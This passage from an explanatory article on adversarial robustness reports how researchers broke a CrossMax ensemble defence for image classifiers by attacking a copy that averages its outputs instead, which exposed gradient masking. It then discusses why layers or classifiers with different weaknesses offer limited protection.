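To build a stronger attack, they then replaced CrossMax with a simple average in a copy of the defence, computed perturbations on that copy, and tested them on the original. They averaged the gradient over many random draws to deal with the randomness. The table gives the defence's accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255. Each row down to the sixth builds on the PGD attack above it.

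| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Perturbations computed without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More draws, a different loss and other adjustments | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from computing the perturbations without CrossMax, then restoring it. These perturbations succeeded more often than those computed on the full defence. This is strong evidence of gradient masking, because they should have failed if CrossMax had made the network truly robust.

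The first version of this evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, gave a figure of 4% for CIFAR-10, but a bug had allowed its perturbations to exceed the budget. The corrected figure is about 11%. For the new version, Zhang and colleagues saved the attacked images and checked them with a separate program.

They tested 100 pictures and averaged the results over ten runs. They used the publicly released version of the defence, so their attack did not directly test the larger models behind the 72% figure. Those models use the same randomness and combination rule, so there is little reason to trust their AutoAttack scores either.

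Perturbations that look like recognisable objects are not a reliable sign of robustness, since Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own successful perturbations looked recognisable. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also argued that their network must be robust because large perturbations against it looked like recognisable objects, as they often do for adversarially trained networks.

### What the failed defence means for the probe readings

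The original probe readings came from attacks aimed only at the output, so the evaluation does not contradict them. The mistake was to infer that the intermediate layers would also resist attacks aimed at them. Similarly, the detector in *A Few Large Shifts* caught standard attacks but missed most of those designed to evade it.

The earlier example of linear classifiers with unrelated weights shows why different weaknesses give limited protection. An attack at 8/255 changed the targeted classifier's score by about 96a and another classifier's by only 1.7a, where a was the size of each weight. If the attacker instead targets ten such classifiers together, shifting each colour value in the direction that harms most of them, each score changes by about 24a on average. This is a quarter of the effect of an attack on that classifier alone, but 14 times the effect of an attack aimed at a different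 classifier.

Combining ten unrelated classifiers therefore has roughly the same effect as cutting the attacker's budget from 8/255 to 2/255. That helps little if each classifier is already easy to fool at 2/255. Stevinson and colleagues' undefended transformers kept less than 14% robust accuracy at that budget. Real layers share most of their computation, so their weaknesses are probably less independent than those of unrelated classifiers, and the protection would be smaller.

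The defence's remaining 11% can't be attributed to the intermediate layers either. Zhang and colleagues attacked the whole system, so the multi-resolution input or the random noise could explain it, and a stronger attack might reduce it further.
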